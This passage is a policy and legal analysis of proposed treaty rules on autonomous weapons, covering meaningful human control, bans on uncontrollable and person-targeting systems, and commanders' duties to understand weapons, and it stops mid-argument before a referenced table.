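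Miller and Human Rights Watch disagree about the level at which humans must have control. Miller thinks a commander needs control over the operation or attack as a whole, not over each use of force. Human Rights Watch wanted control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". A treaty that says only "meaningful human control over the use of force" doesn't settle this question, which matters more than the choice of adjective to describe control.

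Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argues that a vague phrase can help many states agree, but that existing law should limit how vague it is. Every attack would still have to meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, however governments interpreted the phrase. Otherwise a government might defend a disproportionate strike on the grounds that an officer controlled it. Negotiators could add this safeguard in one sentence, and states seem unlikely to object.

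### How the duty, the bans and the positive obligations fit together

In an earlier and simpler proposal, the Campaign's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (Wareham, 2018) asked states to agree on an acceptable level of human control and prohibit weapons that fall below it. The same standard would then define both the duty and the ban.

Many weapons can be under reasonable human control or not, depending on how people use them. A munition that searches for a certain radar signal might be under reasonable control if its user confines it to an empty stretch of sea for an hour. It is not if the user releases it over a port city for a day. A ban on the munition would prevent the second use but also rule out the first.

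The 2019 design puts the general duty into practice through separate rules on a weapon's nature and its use. If the munition could change its own target profile without human authorisation, states could not develop, produce or use it. If its profile were fixed, the munition would be legal, but the positive obligations would make releasing it over the city unlawful.

The ban on weapons that target people rests on a separate argument about human dignity. Docherty would apply the ban whether or not the weapon is under meaningful human control, so it cannot follow from a duty to keep control.

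Campaigners had demanded a ban since 2013, and in 2016 Human Rights Watch was still telling delegates that only a ban could guarantee human control. Proposing positive obligations was risky for them because governments might accept rules for using some of these weapons without agreeing to a ban.

Docherty answers that the positive obligations create no exceptions to the bans. They fill a gap by covering weapons that are acceptable in some uses and not in others, including weapons nobody has thought of yet. This is legally right, because no weapon moves from the forbidden list to the permitted one. It is less reassuring politically. Docherty values bans partly for the stigma they create, and regulating a weapon creates much less stigma than banning it. Governments that dislike the bans could also strike them out during negotiations, keep the obligations, and present the result as a treaty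 on autonomous weapons.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes a similar split among policymakers. Some think modest measures would close off stronger regulation later, while others think even a non-binding declaration could influence behaviour and lay a foundation for future law.

### Why the duty is hard to codify

In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) supports a binding duty to retain meaningful human control and explains why states have found it so difficult to write one. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign, so this account of the problem comes from a supporter of the Campaign.

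Arms control has usually meant defining an object and then banning or counting it. The United States and the Soviet Union had counting rules for nuclear weapons, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted military hardware. Autonomy does not fit this pattern, as Sauer and Rosert argued in 2020. Sauer thinks the CCW's early search for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons was a mistake. States instead have to agree which steps of an attack, from finding a target to firing at it, a human must perform.

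What counts as meaningful human control also varies with the circumstances. Sauer considers a frigate to be under human control if its defences fire by themselves only at incoming missiles, for brief periods, on the open sea. For an AI-enabled gun on a tank in a city, Sauer would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell. No single standard covers both cases, which helps explain why the Campaign's general duty contains so little detail by itself.

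The other difficulty is that armed forces badly want autonomy. Weapons that need no constant radio link are harder to detect and jam, one person can operate many of them, and they react faster than remotely controlled ones. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that states could give up without losing much, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Sauer sees no such substitute for autonomy. Relations between the great powers were also poor, and older arms control agreements were collapsing.

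Sauer still thinks regulation is feasible, and proposes that the CCW proceed in three steps. States would first agree on shared language and on the principle of a positive obligation. They would then compare case studies of particular weapons and situations. Finally, they would draw up minimum design standards, for example for the layout of operators' screens and controls, and levels of supervision that depend on the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission.

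This is a sensible plan for drafting, but it does little about the military incentives. Sauer relies on public pressure to counter those, citing the Campaign's polling, in which opposition to the weapons rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018. Opposition was 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. These polls don't measure whether any government would face consequences for ignoring public opinion. Sauer did not expect a quick breakthrough, predicting that the CCW would probably produce no more than a political declaration or a catalogue of best practices, and that the talks might break down completely.

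## The ban on weapons that cannot be meaningfully controlled

The Campaign's first ban would apply to weapons that nobody can control well enough. Docherty describes these weapons as unacceptable because of their design rather than how they are used. If a munition has no off switch and drifts with the wind, for example, choosing where and when to use it will not give the user enough control.

The distinction matters because the ban covers development and production as well as use. An official deciding whether a factory may build a weapon can assess only its design, so the treaty needs a test that can be applied to a design. Campaigners have proposed several such tests since 2019.

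### The competing tests

The Campaign's November 2019 paper would ban systems that "become too complex for human users to understand" and therefore have unpredictable and inexplicable effects. Docherty wrote that such systems might apply force based on prior machine learning or allow critical parameters to change without human authorisation. The paper doesn't specify how much a user has to understand. Few air-defence officers could explain how their radar processes signals, but people don't generally consider radar uncontrollable for that reason.

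Article 36 published more specific tests for target profiles in the same month. It would ban weapons whose profiles come from machine learning if commanders do not know the actual characteristics that trigger force. It would also ban weapons whose profiles change after activation without a commander's approval.

Learned profiles may make a weapon's mistakes harder to predict. An engineer who knows that a munition responds to the heat and shape of an engine can guess that a warm lorry might set it off. A neural network learns its features from training data, and Moyes points out that the things it mistakes for a target may not look like one to a human.

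If a weapon's profile changes after activation, the commander's legal judgement was based on the old profile. A government might argue that such changes need no new review because its lawyers had already approved the weapon's ability to change. Moyes thought this argument would defeat the purpose of weapon reviews. In Moyes's view, changes between missions are acceptable as long as someone has approved the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it.

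Stop Killer Robots' current policy gives different examples: weapons whose location or duration of operation cannot be limited, and weapons whose mission parameters, such as the area or type of target, could change during an operation without human approval. It no longer mentions machine learning.

### How the wording moved

Article 36 changed its position on learned profiles more than once. In August 2019, Moyes suggested a ban on self-changing profiles, but the paper's detailed rules addressed learned profiles only by requiring users to understand them. The paper's summary went further and proposed prohibiting profiles that nobody can effectively understand. By November, the proposed ban included learned profiles. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposes banning any system that users cannot operate in line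 with the positive obligations. Whether a learned profile of an enemy tank is permitted would depend on the agreed rule, how that particular system learns, and what its outputs do in the weapon.

The Campaign's wording became stricter in February 2020, before later becoming vaguer. That month, Docherty gave systems "that apply force based on machine learning" as the example of excessive complexity, dropping the earlier "might". The phrase "unpredictable and inexplicable effects" also became "unpredictable or inexplicable effects". This second change may have been ordinary editing, but it widens the ban to cover a weapon that behaves as expected for reasons nobody can explain.

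### One weapon under each test

A hypothetical loitering munition hunts tanks. Its neural network learned to recognise them from thousands of images, and the engineers froze the network before delivery. In trials it attacked 97 of 100 tanks and one of 1,000 other vehicles. Nobody can say which features of an image trigger an attack. The user confines the munition to a chosen area for an hour and can call it back. A second version is identical except that its network keeps adjusting itself in flight.

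| Test | Frozen network | Network that learns in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex, with unpredictable *and* inexplicable effects (November 2019) | Probably no ban, because trials predict its behaviour | Ban |
| Too complex, with unpredictable *or* inexplicable effects (February 2020) | Ban | Ban |
| Learned profile with triggers the commander does not know (November 2019) | Ban, on the main wording | Ban |
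| Profile that changes after activation without approval (November 2019) | No ban | Ban |
| No way to limit location or duration (current policy) | No ban | No ban |
| Mission parameters that can change without approval (current policy) | No ban | Unclear |
| No way to meet the positive obligations (2024) | Depends on the evidence about this system | Probably a ban |

It is not certain that the frozen network fails Article 36's test for learned profiles. Article 36 explains in brackets that the test concerns commanders who cannot assess whether conditions that produce "false positives" are present. If further trials showed that the munition's only mistakes involve one type of combine harvester, a commander could keep it away from farmland. The munition would still fail the test's main wording, because the commander would not know why the network mistakes the harvester for a target, but it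 would satisfy the bracketed explanation, because the commander could assess where false positives might occur.

The Campaign's current examples may not cover the second version. The munition still searches for tanks in the same area and for the same hour, so arguably no mission parameter has changed, even though it now classifies a different pattern of pixels as a tank. Article 36's wording covers this change because it refers to the profile itself. The Campaign could still rely on its general ban on weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, but negotiators would do better to adopt Article 36's test for this case.

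### Whether the ban reaches machine learning as such

The February 2020 text comes close to banning all weapons that apply force on the basis of machine learning. Machine learning would be a poor criterion for a ban, because the problem is that people cannot tell what will trigger the weapon, and machine learning is only one cause of this. An engineer could use machine learning to choose a single weight threshold for an anti-vehicle mine, and everyone would understand the result. An engineer could also write a hundred thousand rules by hand that nobody could understand.

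Article 36 has since rejected the broad reading, arguing that "AI" covers too many techniques to regulate directly and that a treaty should instead impose duties of human understanding and action. Under this approach, a navy that added a learned classifier to its missile defences would not face an automatic ban, as long as it could show that its crews still understood what would make the system fire.

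The drawback is that governments would judge their own weapons. Article 36 expects much of the evaluation to happen in national weapon reviews, although Moyes warned in 2019 that such reviews could not be enough by themselves because each state conducts its own. Docherty argued for bans partly on the grounds that clear ones are easier to monitor, but outsiders can hardly monitor a ban whose application depends on trial results that a defence ministry keeps secret.

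The 2024 version may also be redundant as a rule about use. Article 36's sample wording obliges users to understand a weapon sufficiently, and then prohibits the use of systems that cannot be sufficiently understood. Anyone who broke the second rule would already have broken the first. The ban adds to the duty only if it also prohibits states from developing and making such weapons.

### Development, production and dual-use research

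The Campaign wanted the ban to cover more than use. Docherty gives two reasons for this, to strengthen the stigma and to keep fundamentally flawed weapons from being created and then spreading. A ban on use alone would let a state build up a stockpile and promise not to use it.

Software that recognises a truck for a traffic camera can also recognise one for a missile, so such a ban could stop useful research. To avoid this, Docherty proposes separate rules for research and production. States would have to ban research and development on technology that could be used only in fully autonomous weapons, or that is explicitly intended for them. They could not produce weapons from dual-use technology if those weapons would lack meaningful human control. Autonomous civilian technology and unarmed autonomous military technology would remain legal.

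Under this rule, a laboratory could develop the tank-recognising network for a reconnaissance drone, but a company that then built it into the munition would have to stop if the result was uncontrollable. The rule for research is weak, because hardly any software is useful only in a banned weapon and a laboratory can avoid an "explicit" intention by not writing one down. The ban therefore depends mostly on the rule for production. This is probably the right approach, since an inspector can at least examine what a factory makes.

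The ban on development fits badly with Article 36's later approach. If the legality of a learned profile depends on how well people can understand and predict it, engineers have to build and test a prototype to find out whether it is legal. A treaty that banned development from the start would prevent those tests. Negotiators could allow prototypes for evaluation and ban further development of any system that fails, but the Campaign does not discuss this option in its papers.

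### Is the ban already law?

International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot reliably direct them at a military target or limit their effects as the law requires. Governments that oppose new law can argue that the Campaign's proposed ban is therefore unnecessary.

The existing rule covers some of these weapons, but it is unclear how many. The ICRC concludes only that autonomous weapons are "potentially" indiscriminate by nature under this rule if they work in opaque ways, for instance because machine learning changes their functioning after activation. It therefore wants an express ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, so that developers and users know where the limit is. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes an ICRC official who lists unpredictable weapons among "the most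 unacceptable" kinds but stresses that the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

Moyes adds that weapon reviews compare a weapon only with existing obligations, and that no obligation explicitly covers a system that writes its own target profiles. Reviewers in two countries could examine the same weapon in good faith and disagree. The proposed treaty would also apply to policing, where the humanitarian rule does not help.

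The Campaign's ban also differs in substance from the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons, because it depends on whether a person can judge the attack beforehand rather than on where the weapon's force lands. The frozen tank-hunter might hit almost nothing but tanks and so satisfy the existing rule, even though its commander could not explain any of its strikes.

Governments have kept their draft close to the existing rule. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would forbid the use of systems that are "inherently indiscriminate", and of systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit in the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the draft's prohibitions "largely reiterate" existing law, and asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack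 meaningful human control. One delegation made a similar request, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) was warning that the focus on legal compliance risked playing down the broader importance of human control. Much of the governments' draft does repeat existing law, but Stop Killer Robots' proposal does not.

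### Opaque but reliable weapons

A harder objection is that people can trust a machine they do not understand if it has performed well in tests. Hua (2020) goes further in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that human control could make future learning weapons worse at obeying the law because they might process far more intelligence than a person could, and faster.

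Hua imagines a weapon that selects a target for a strike that would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and picks another target that seems more obviously lawful, but the second strike does more harm. (The article says the second strike kills fewer than ten civilians, which must be a slip, because the supervisor would then have been right to intervene.) If this can happen, the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians might require commanders to keep humans out of the decision.

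Hua replaces meaningful human control with a test from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, which requires only that a weapon's compliance with the law be reasonably predictable. Once a weapon passes, nobody has to supervise it during its mission. Hua would add a duty to make compliance as predictable as feasible. Developers would also have to test the weapon with different operators, because some people trust machines too much and others override them for bad reasons.

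The evidence for Hua's optimism is thin and comes largely from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human players of the board game Go by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and every game has a clear result, whereas an army often does not know whom a strike has killed. Hua also concedes that training a weapon for every eventuality could take impossibly large amounts of data. But the article is about future weapons, and its basic point does not depend on Go, since an opaque recogniser might well make fewer mistakes than a crude heat profile that everyone understands.

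Moyes answers that testers find only the mistakes they look for. If they try a munition on armoured vehicles alone, they cannot tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. Even a low error rate is of little use without knowledge of the surroundings. The imaginary tank-hunter wrongly attacked one in 1,000 other vehicles. At that rate, the expected number of false matches is 0.005 if it scans five civilian trucks in a desert, but 20 if it scans 20,000 vehicles on a motorway, enough to use up the munition and many more like it. The true rate could be much higher if local vehicles differ from those in the trials, and every copy of the munition would have the same flaw.

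This reply justifies requiring tests and limits on where people use the weapon, but not banning every opaque system, so the Campaign's 2020 wording seems too broad. A profile that changes itself is different, because trials of the original version provide little evidence of how the weapon behaves after the change.

The two sides disagree less about prediction than Hua's criticism of meaningful human control suggests, since Schuller's test and Article 36's 2024 approach both call for evidence about a particular weapon. They differ over explanation. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) argues that users should be able to understand and explain an attack's effects afterwards. If the tank-hunter hits a bus and nobody can find out why, the army cannot correct the fault or tell the next commander how to avoid it. That is a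 drawback even if such accidents are rare, but negotiators would have to weigh it against any lives the more accurate weapon saves.

### When the setting decides

The remaining objection is that control depends on the setting, so no design is inherently uncontrollable and the line between banned and regulated weapons keeps shifting. The same tank-hunting weapon, for example, would be judged differently in the desert than on a motorway.

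Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2024 that states must prohibit systems whose "technical configuration or environment of use" prevents users from meeting the requirements for control. The proposed ban therefore depends on where a system is used as well as how it is configured. Article 36 likewise wants rules about processes rather than objects.

This makes the ban more realistic but blurs Docherty's distinction between design and manner of use. It also makes the ban hard to apply to production, because a manufacturer cannot know where an army will use its munitions. If the tank-hunter became a banned weapon because of the motorway, its manufacturer might have broken the law by building something that is legal in the desert.

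Negotiators could solve this by writing two prohibitions. The first would ban the development, production and use of weapons that cannot be controlled in any realistic setting. The second would ban the use of any other autonomous weapon in a setting where its user cannot control it. The governments' draft already has a similar division, with one paragraph that applies "in all circumstances" and another that depends on the circumstances of use. However, both paragraphs cover only use, not development or production.

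The full ban would then be quite narrow. A commander can make most weapons controllable, including many that rely on a frozen neural network, by confining them to a small, empty area for a short time. Confinement does not work for a weapon that nobody can confine, or one that can change its own limits. The Campaign currently uses these two as its examples, which may be why its list no longer includes machine learning.

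## The ban on weapons that target people

The proposed treaty would ban some weapons even if an army strictly limited where and when they were used. For example, an army could assign a sentry gun to a fenced strip fifty metres wide, run it for an hour at a time, and train its operator until they knew exactly which heat shapes make it fire. The operator could also switch it off at any moment. This would pass most of the tests for human control in the Campaign's papers, but the treaty would still ban the gun because it targets the heat shape of a human body.

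Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) defines the category as sensor-based weapons whose target profiles are meant to represent people, for instance by weight, heat, movement or biometrics. The ban would apply "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots objects to how these weapons identify the people they attack, and human control over who activates a weapon, where, and for how long doesn't change that. Its leaflet on the treaty's structure extends the ban to non-lethal weapons, so the ban would also cover a sensor-based gun loaded with rubber bullets.

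### How the demand hardened

The ban gained prominence after February 2020, when Docherty removed the tentative "could" that had been in the Campaign's text in November 2019. In October 2020, Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* gave the ban its own heading, "human dignity-based prohibitions", next to the prohibitions based on control. Early in 2021, Stop Killer Robots called it "one of three pillars" of the treaty. In November 2021, the coalition's guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, listed it ahead of the ban on weapons that nobody can control.

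*Machines not targeting people*, a podcast that Article 36 released in July 2021 (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi 2021), makes the political reasons for the ban fairly clear. Moyes expected the rules on human control to be open-ended, so that states would have to work out their meaning together. A rule against sensors that target people, by contrast, is easy to state, so a treaty containing it might influence governments that never joined. Armies would also lose little, because they had hardly adopted such weapons apart from antipersonnel mines, which most states had already given up.

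The point about cost is becoming outdated. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a UN meeting about reports from Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy". In January 2026, an American defence memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

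Moyes called the ban a moral and precautionary response and did not claim that existing law requires it. The proposal therefore depends on the strength of the arguments for it.

### Dignity and how someone becomes a target

The dignity argument is about how people are killed, so it would apply even if a weapon only ever killed enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with the Harvard clinic, argues that killing respects a person's worth only if whoever does it understands the value of a life. A machine does not understand this, and it lacks the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. It also relies on a description of targets that developers wrote earlier, when no life was at stake, so nobody considers the actual person at the moment of attack. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation", which its *Targeting people and digital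 dehumanisation* (2023) defines as reducing humans to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them.

Maya Brehm set out the argument about process more fully in 2019. In Article 36's *Targeting people*, she separates the danger of targeting the wrong people from the problem of "targeting people wrongly", which she describes as unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

"Unreasoned" refers to the loss of discretion. The law of war addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and they may hold fire even when someone fits the description of a lawful target. A commander who relies on a profile gives up that choice in advance, whatever then happens in front of the sensor. The killing is unaccountable if nobody can give investigators, courts and victims the brief, intelligible explanation they need of how the sensor readings led to this person's death. It is unjust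 if the profile disadvantages people for traits they cannot easily change, such as their sex. Brehm calls it inhumane because it fails to treat the person as a fellow human being of equal worth.

The sentry gun's owner could explain that it fired because something warm and roughly human in shape crossed the strip. That explains the machine's behaviour, but it is hardly a reason for killing that particular person, so Brehm's complaint about reasons applies even to a simple, transparent weapon. The appeal to compassion is weaker, because soldiers also kill out of fear and anger, and Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine would feel neither.

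The case for the ban rests on the premise that nobody should be killed by a process in which no human considered them. This is a moral premise, so no weapons trial could confirm or refute it. Many people seem to share it. In the global survey that Stop Killer Robots cites, the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that they would "cross a moral line".

### The risk of hitting the wrong people

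The argument from error does not depend on that premise. In war, attackers may target members of the enemy's armed forces, fighters with a continuous combat role in an armed group, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. They may not target anyone who is surrendering, captured, or defenceless because of wounds. When in doubt about a person, they must presume that the person is protected.

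These categories depend on what people are doing and can change within seconds. Brehm argues that detecting a firearm, even in combination with a person's clothing, gestures, height and location, would not be enough to classify them as a lawful target. Medics, for example, may wear a military uniform and carry a light weapon, and they keep their protection even without a red cross emblem. Brehm also points to "signature strikes", American drone attacks on unidentified men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with militants. People reviewed every attack, but critics still objected that the patterns did not correspond to the legal categories.

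As with the tank-hunting munition on the motorway, a small error rate can still lead to many mistaken attacks. In a village of 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians, a weapon that checked everyone and classified 99% of each group correctly would attack about 20 fighters and 20 civilians. The weapon would need to be far more accurate than that before an army could responsibly release it there.

Human Rights Watch goes further and calls it implausible that machines could ever make these judgements adequately. That is a forecast, and people have often been wrong about what computers would never do. The argument from error is sound for target profiles based on heat, weight or the outline of a rifle, but it supports a ban on future systems only as a precaution.

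### Discrimination

A target profile can discriminate by design. An army might define its targets as men of fighting age, as some militaries already do informally when they count the dead or assess a threat. A profile can also discriminate by accident. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a system that might learn to treat male civilians as combatants because most combatants in the military records it was trained on are men.

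The organisation's evidence on race comes from civilian software. Researchers tested three commercial programs and found that all three misjudged the gender of light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was more than 20% in one program and more than 34% in the other two. These figures date from 2018 and concern a different task, so they are weak evidence of the error rates of a weapon built now. They do show that a program can perform well on average but very poorly for one group.

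The material on disability is more specific to weapons. A system might mistake a cane for a gun, classify an unusual gait as a threat, or give a spoken warning that a deaf person cannot hear. In one test that Human Rights Watch describes, a model would have used force against a person moving backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. With more training data, the model made the same mistake with higher confidence. This is a single test, but training sets are likely to underrepresent rare ways of moving.

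Developers can reduce some biases by collecting more data, but this means more surveillance of the groups concerned. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that anyone's personal data could be used to train an autonomous weapon without their knowledge. Governments can also reply that soldiers and police officers are biased. Human Rights Watch answers that people can learn to check their prejudices and can be punished for acting on them. That is true, but engineers can test a machine, unlike a soldier, for bias on thousands of cases before anyone uses it.

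Discrimination by itself is a reason to forbid only some target profiles, because a gun that fires at every warm body does not single out anyone by race or sex. The Stop Killer Robots advisory note argues that a weapon that sorts people raises the problems of error and bias, while one that does not sort them strikes everyone in the area, which risks being indiscriminate. An army could avoid both problems only by making sure that no protected person is in the area.

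### Who has to prove what

Armies might try to do that by clearing an area, declaring it closed and releasing the weapon inside. Some call such an area a "kill box". Minor and colleagues point out that soldiers can still be wounded inside it, and the weapon would have to recognise that they are no longer lawful targets. Civilians may also stay behind or wander in.

Their larger worry is that the burden of proof could shift. At present the attacker has to establish that a person is a lawful target. If an army drops leaflets and then treats anyone who remains as a target, people in the area have to show that they are not targets, or leave. Brehm gives another example, in which armies equip medics with markers that a sensor can read. The markers would help at first, but then a medic without one might have to prove that they deserved protection, although the law protects medics because of their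 work, not because they wear a marker.

Moyes adds that software would fix labels, such as "combatant", that the law leaves open. A commander has to decide whether a particular person is a combatant at that moment, and Moyes thinks the law depends on people making that decision anew each time.

This argument is more speculative than the one about error because it depends on a prediction about how military habits would change. Armies already mark and fence minefields, as Brehm acknowledges, and the law requires them to. Brehm replies that such measures limit the harm from existing weapons, whereas a new weapon ought to make lawful conduct easier, and that a state should not introduce one that works only if civilians rearrange their lives around it. The prediction about leaflets and closed zones is plausible enough to justify some caution, though it could equally support a ban on using kill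 boxes.

### Police and borders

Outside war, the case for the ban is much simpler. Police cannot lawfully target anyone for belonging to a particular group. UN principles from 1990 allow officers to use firearms only in narrow circumstances, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are insufficient.

Under these requirements, an officer has to judge whether there is a threat, how much force it justifies, and whether talking could end the confrontation. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do any of this reliably. It also notes that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, and that the robot might mistake their fear for aggression. At protests, peaceful participants may wear helmets, gas masks or face coverings, and some carry mock weapons. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that police must never use fully autonomous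 weapons that can apply lethal force against people at an assembly.

The report also predicts that these weapons would frighten people away from protesting, even if a government never fired them. This seems likely, but no police force has provided a test case, so the prediction is based on a philosopher's argument and the known effects of surveillance.

In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), published when the report came out, lead author Docherty also raised border control. The police standard is easy to apply there. A family climbing a fence at night matches a human heat profile as well as an armed gang does, and crossing a border illegally does not in itself threaten anyone's life. A gun that fired at people because they matched that profile would violate the standard even if it worked as designed.

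Human rights law already forbids most of the uses of autonomous weapons against people that Human Rights Watch fears. The treaty would also ban developing and producing these weapons, so that a ministry could not buy them first and argue about the rules during a crisis.

### Three objections

The law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, on the usual reading even when they pose no immediate danger, so it can seem odd to forbid a machine from doing the same. Minor and colleagues reply that combatants stop being lawful targets when they are wounded or surrender, and that a fixed target profile cannot account for this change. This reply holds without relying on dignity, at least until someone builds a machine that recognises surrender. Brehm's other answer, that a human may choose to spare a lawful target, does rely on dignity. An enemy soldier has no legal right to that mercy, so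 losing the chance of it matters only if a person ought to decide each killing.

Critics also point out that shells and bombs do not recognise anyone's humanity. Moyes would answer by distinguishing weapons that strike a "where and when" from those that strike a "what". A gunner who shells a trench believes that enemy soldiers are in it now, whereas the user of a sentry gun has approved a type of target and waits for something to match. The difference is real, but it is smallest for a well-confined gun that runs for a few minutes in front of an advancing enemy. Its user knows roughly who is coming, and the gunner does not consider the people in the trench as individuals either. Anyone who accepts the shell but rejects the gun in this case has to believe that selection by a machine is wrong in itself, so Moyes's reply depends on the dignity premise.

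The most difficult objection to the ban is that a precise machine might spare civilians. If an army would otherwise shell a village, small drones that attack only people who are firing rifles could save many lives. Brehm calls such hopes "imaginary techno-fixes" and gives the example of the "Ethical Governor", software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed to keep a weapon within the law. Governments should not write rules around a machine that nobody has shown to work, but a ban on development would also prevent anyone from showing that it does.

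If the weapon worked, the argument from error would be a reason to use it. Human Rights Watch would still object, because it holds that the dignity concern remains even when a weapon makes no errors. This position is coherent, but campaigners rarely state that holding it means accepting that more civilians may die so that machines do not select people as targets.

For anyone who doubts the dignity premise, a better argument for the ban is that an exception for precise weapons would be very hard to enforce. Each government would certify its own weapons as precise, and cheap, less precise copies would spread. A simple rule might then protect more civilians overall, even if it excluded a few weapons that would have performed well. This argument rests on a prediction about how states behave, which better evidence could overturn. In policing, the case for the ban hardly needs the dignity premise.

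### Crewed tanks, buildings and the wording of the ban

The ban depends on what the weapon looks for, not on who dies. Negotiators could write it as a rule about design, use, or both. The landmine treaty uses a design rule, covering mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". In 2024, Article 36 suggested prohibiting "using" autonomous weapons systems to target people directly. The Red Cross, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, wants to prohibit systems "designed or used to apply force against persons". The choice affects the outcome in some cases but not others.

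| Case | Rule about design | Rule about use |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that seeks tanks and kills the crew | No ban | No ban |
| Munition that seeks a type of building and kills the people inside | No ban | No ban |
| Ship's missile defence that hits an aircraft and kills the pilot | No ban | No ban |
| Vehicle-seeking weapon placed where only people can trigger it | No ban | Ban |
| Sentry gun with an automatic mode that its crew never uses | Ban | No ban |
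| The same gun firing automatically at people | Ban | Ban |

A tank-hunting munition kills the crew because a sensor matched the tank's engine to a target profile, and nobody considered them as individuals. If that is what makes a sentry gun that targets people wrong, it is hard to see why the munition is acceptable. Brehm concedes that many of the objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, which may be justifiable in limited circumstances. Treating the two differently makes more sense as a way to guard against targeting mistakes, because a tank is a military object almost wherever it is, while a person's status depends on what they are doing. The Stop Killer Robots advisory note leaves tank-hunting munitions to the rest of the treaty, which would still ban any that nobody can control.

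The same reasoning applies to buildings, as long as the profile describes the building. If the munition also checks for body heat and strikes only occupied houses, its profile includes people and the ban should apply. A munition that homes in on a particular mobile phone is a harder case, because the phone is an object but the intended target is its owner. The advisory note covers "proxy indicators" of people, which would arguably include the phone. Negotiators should say so explicitly, especially since a phone's signal does not show who is carrying it.

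The pilot's case is a failure of control. A crew that left a missile defence system on automatic beside a busy airport would break the treaty's positive obligations, but it would not be targeting people in the ban's sense, because the system detects fast-moving objects.

The fourth case shows why a rule about design alone is not enough. Suppose an army takes a weapon that responds to any passing object heavier than a motorcycle, lowers the threshold a little, and places it on a mountain footpath too narrow for vehicles. The manufacturer built an anti-vehicle weapon, but on that path only people will set it off. A rule about use would cover this case if it did not require proof of what the commander was thinking. An inspector could ask whether anything except people was likely to match the weapon's target profile there.

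A rule that covered only use would let a state build thousands of sentry guns, keep them in manual mode, and change the setting when a war began. According to Minor and colleagues, the South Korean maker of the Super aEgis II sentry gun did not originally require a person to approve each shot, and added that safeguard because customers were afraid of mistakes. Another customer could ask for it to be removed.

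The design rule also needs careful wording. A 2019 German army paper described the problematic weapons as those intended primarily to apply lethal force against persons alone. Under that definition, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by designing a gun for a second purpose, such as shooting at vehicles, or by making it less lethal. The wording "designed or used" closes most of these loopholes if "designed" covers any mode in which the weapon selects people. A gun that can detect people but cannot fire without an operator's decision would remain legal, although it may differ from a banned weapon by only one line of software.

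## Duties to understand the weapon and predict its effects

The proposed bans would leave many autonomous weapons legal, including munitions that search for and attack vehicles or radars, but only if their users knew enough about them. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty to ensure that users can anticipate an attack's effects and explain them afterwards. Users would need a working understanding of the weapon and the place where they use it, and the weapon would have to be predictable and reliable.

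Moyes describes a munition that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander might consider using it to destroy enemy armoured vehicles in an area where civilians are also driving.

### What will set it off

The commander first has to know everything that is likely to trigger the weapon, including things nobody wants to hit. Moyes, writing for Article 36, says commanders need not know the sensor values if they know that the weapon attacks warm engines and that buses have them. Docherty suggests that a treaty could require this understanding before activation. Moyes adds that commanders should understand how much force the weapon applies, since a warhead that scatters fragments endangers more bystanders than a bullet. When judging whether an attack is legal, they should also not assume that the weapon will detect civilians and avoid hitting them.

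A commander who released the weapon believing that it attacks only tanks would breach this duty. Moyes calls it "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to claim not to have known that civilian vehicles matched the profile. But the testers may have tried the weapon only on tanks, so Moyes also expects them to find out what else triggers it and tell its users.

The campaigners mostly define the duty by what a user must know, but a treaty binds states. Inspectors can check whether an army tested the weapon on buses, for example, and whether the manual mentions the result, but they can't verify what an officer knows. Negotiators should therefore also oblige states to produce this knowledge and pass it on. Otherwise a state could blame an officer for not knowing something its own manual left out.

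### What is in the area

A commander who fully understands a weapon may still have little idea what it will hit. Article 36 (2024) therefore lists understanding the system and evaluating the context as separate duties. Docherty similarly wants operators to know who and what is in the battlespace.

A calculation shows why the duties are separate. Suppose a weapon more selective than the engine-heat one uses an image recogniser that matches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly matches 2% of civilian ones. The weapon checks each vehicle once and attacks every match. The last two rows of the table show the results for a better recogniser.

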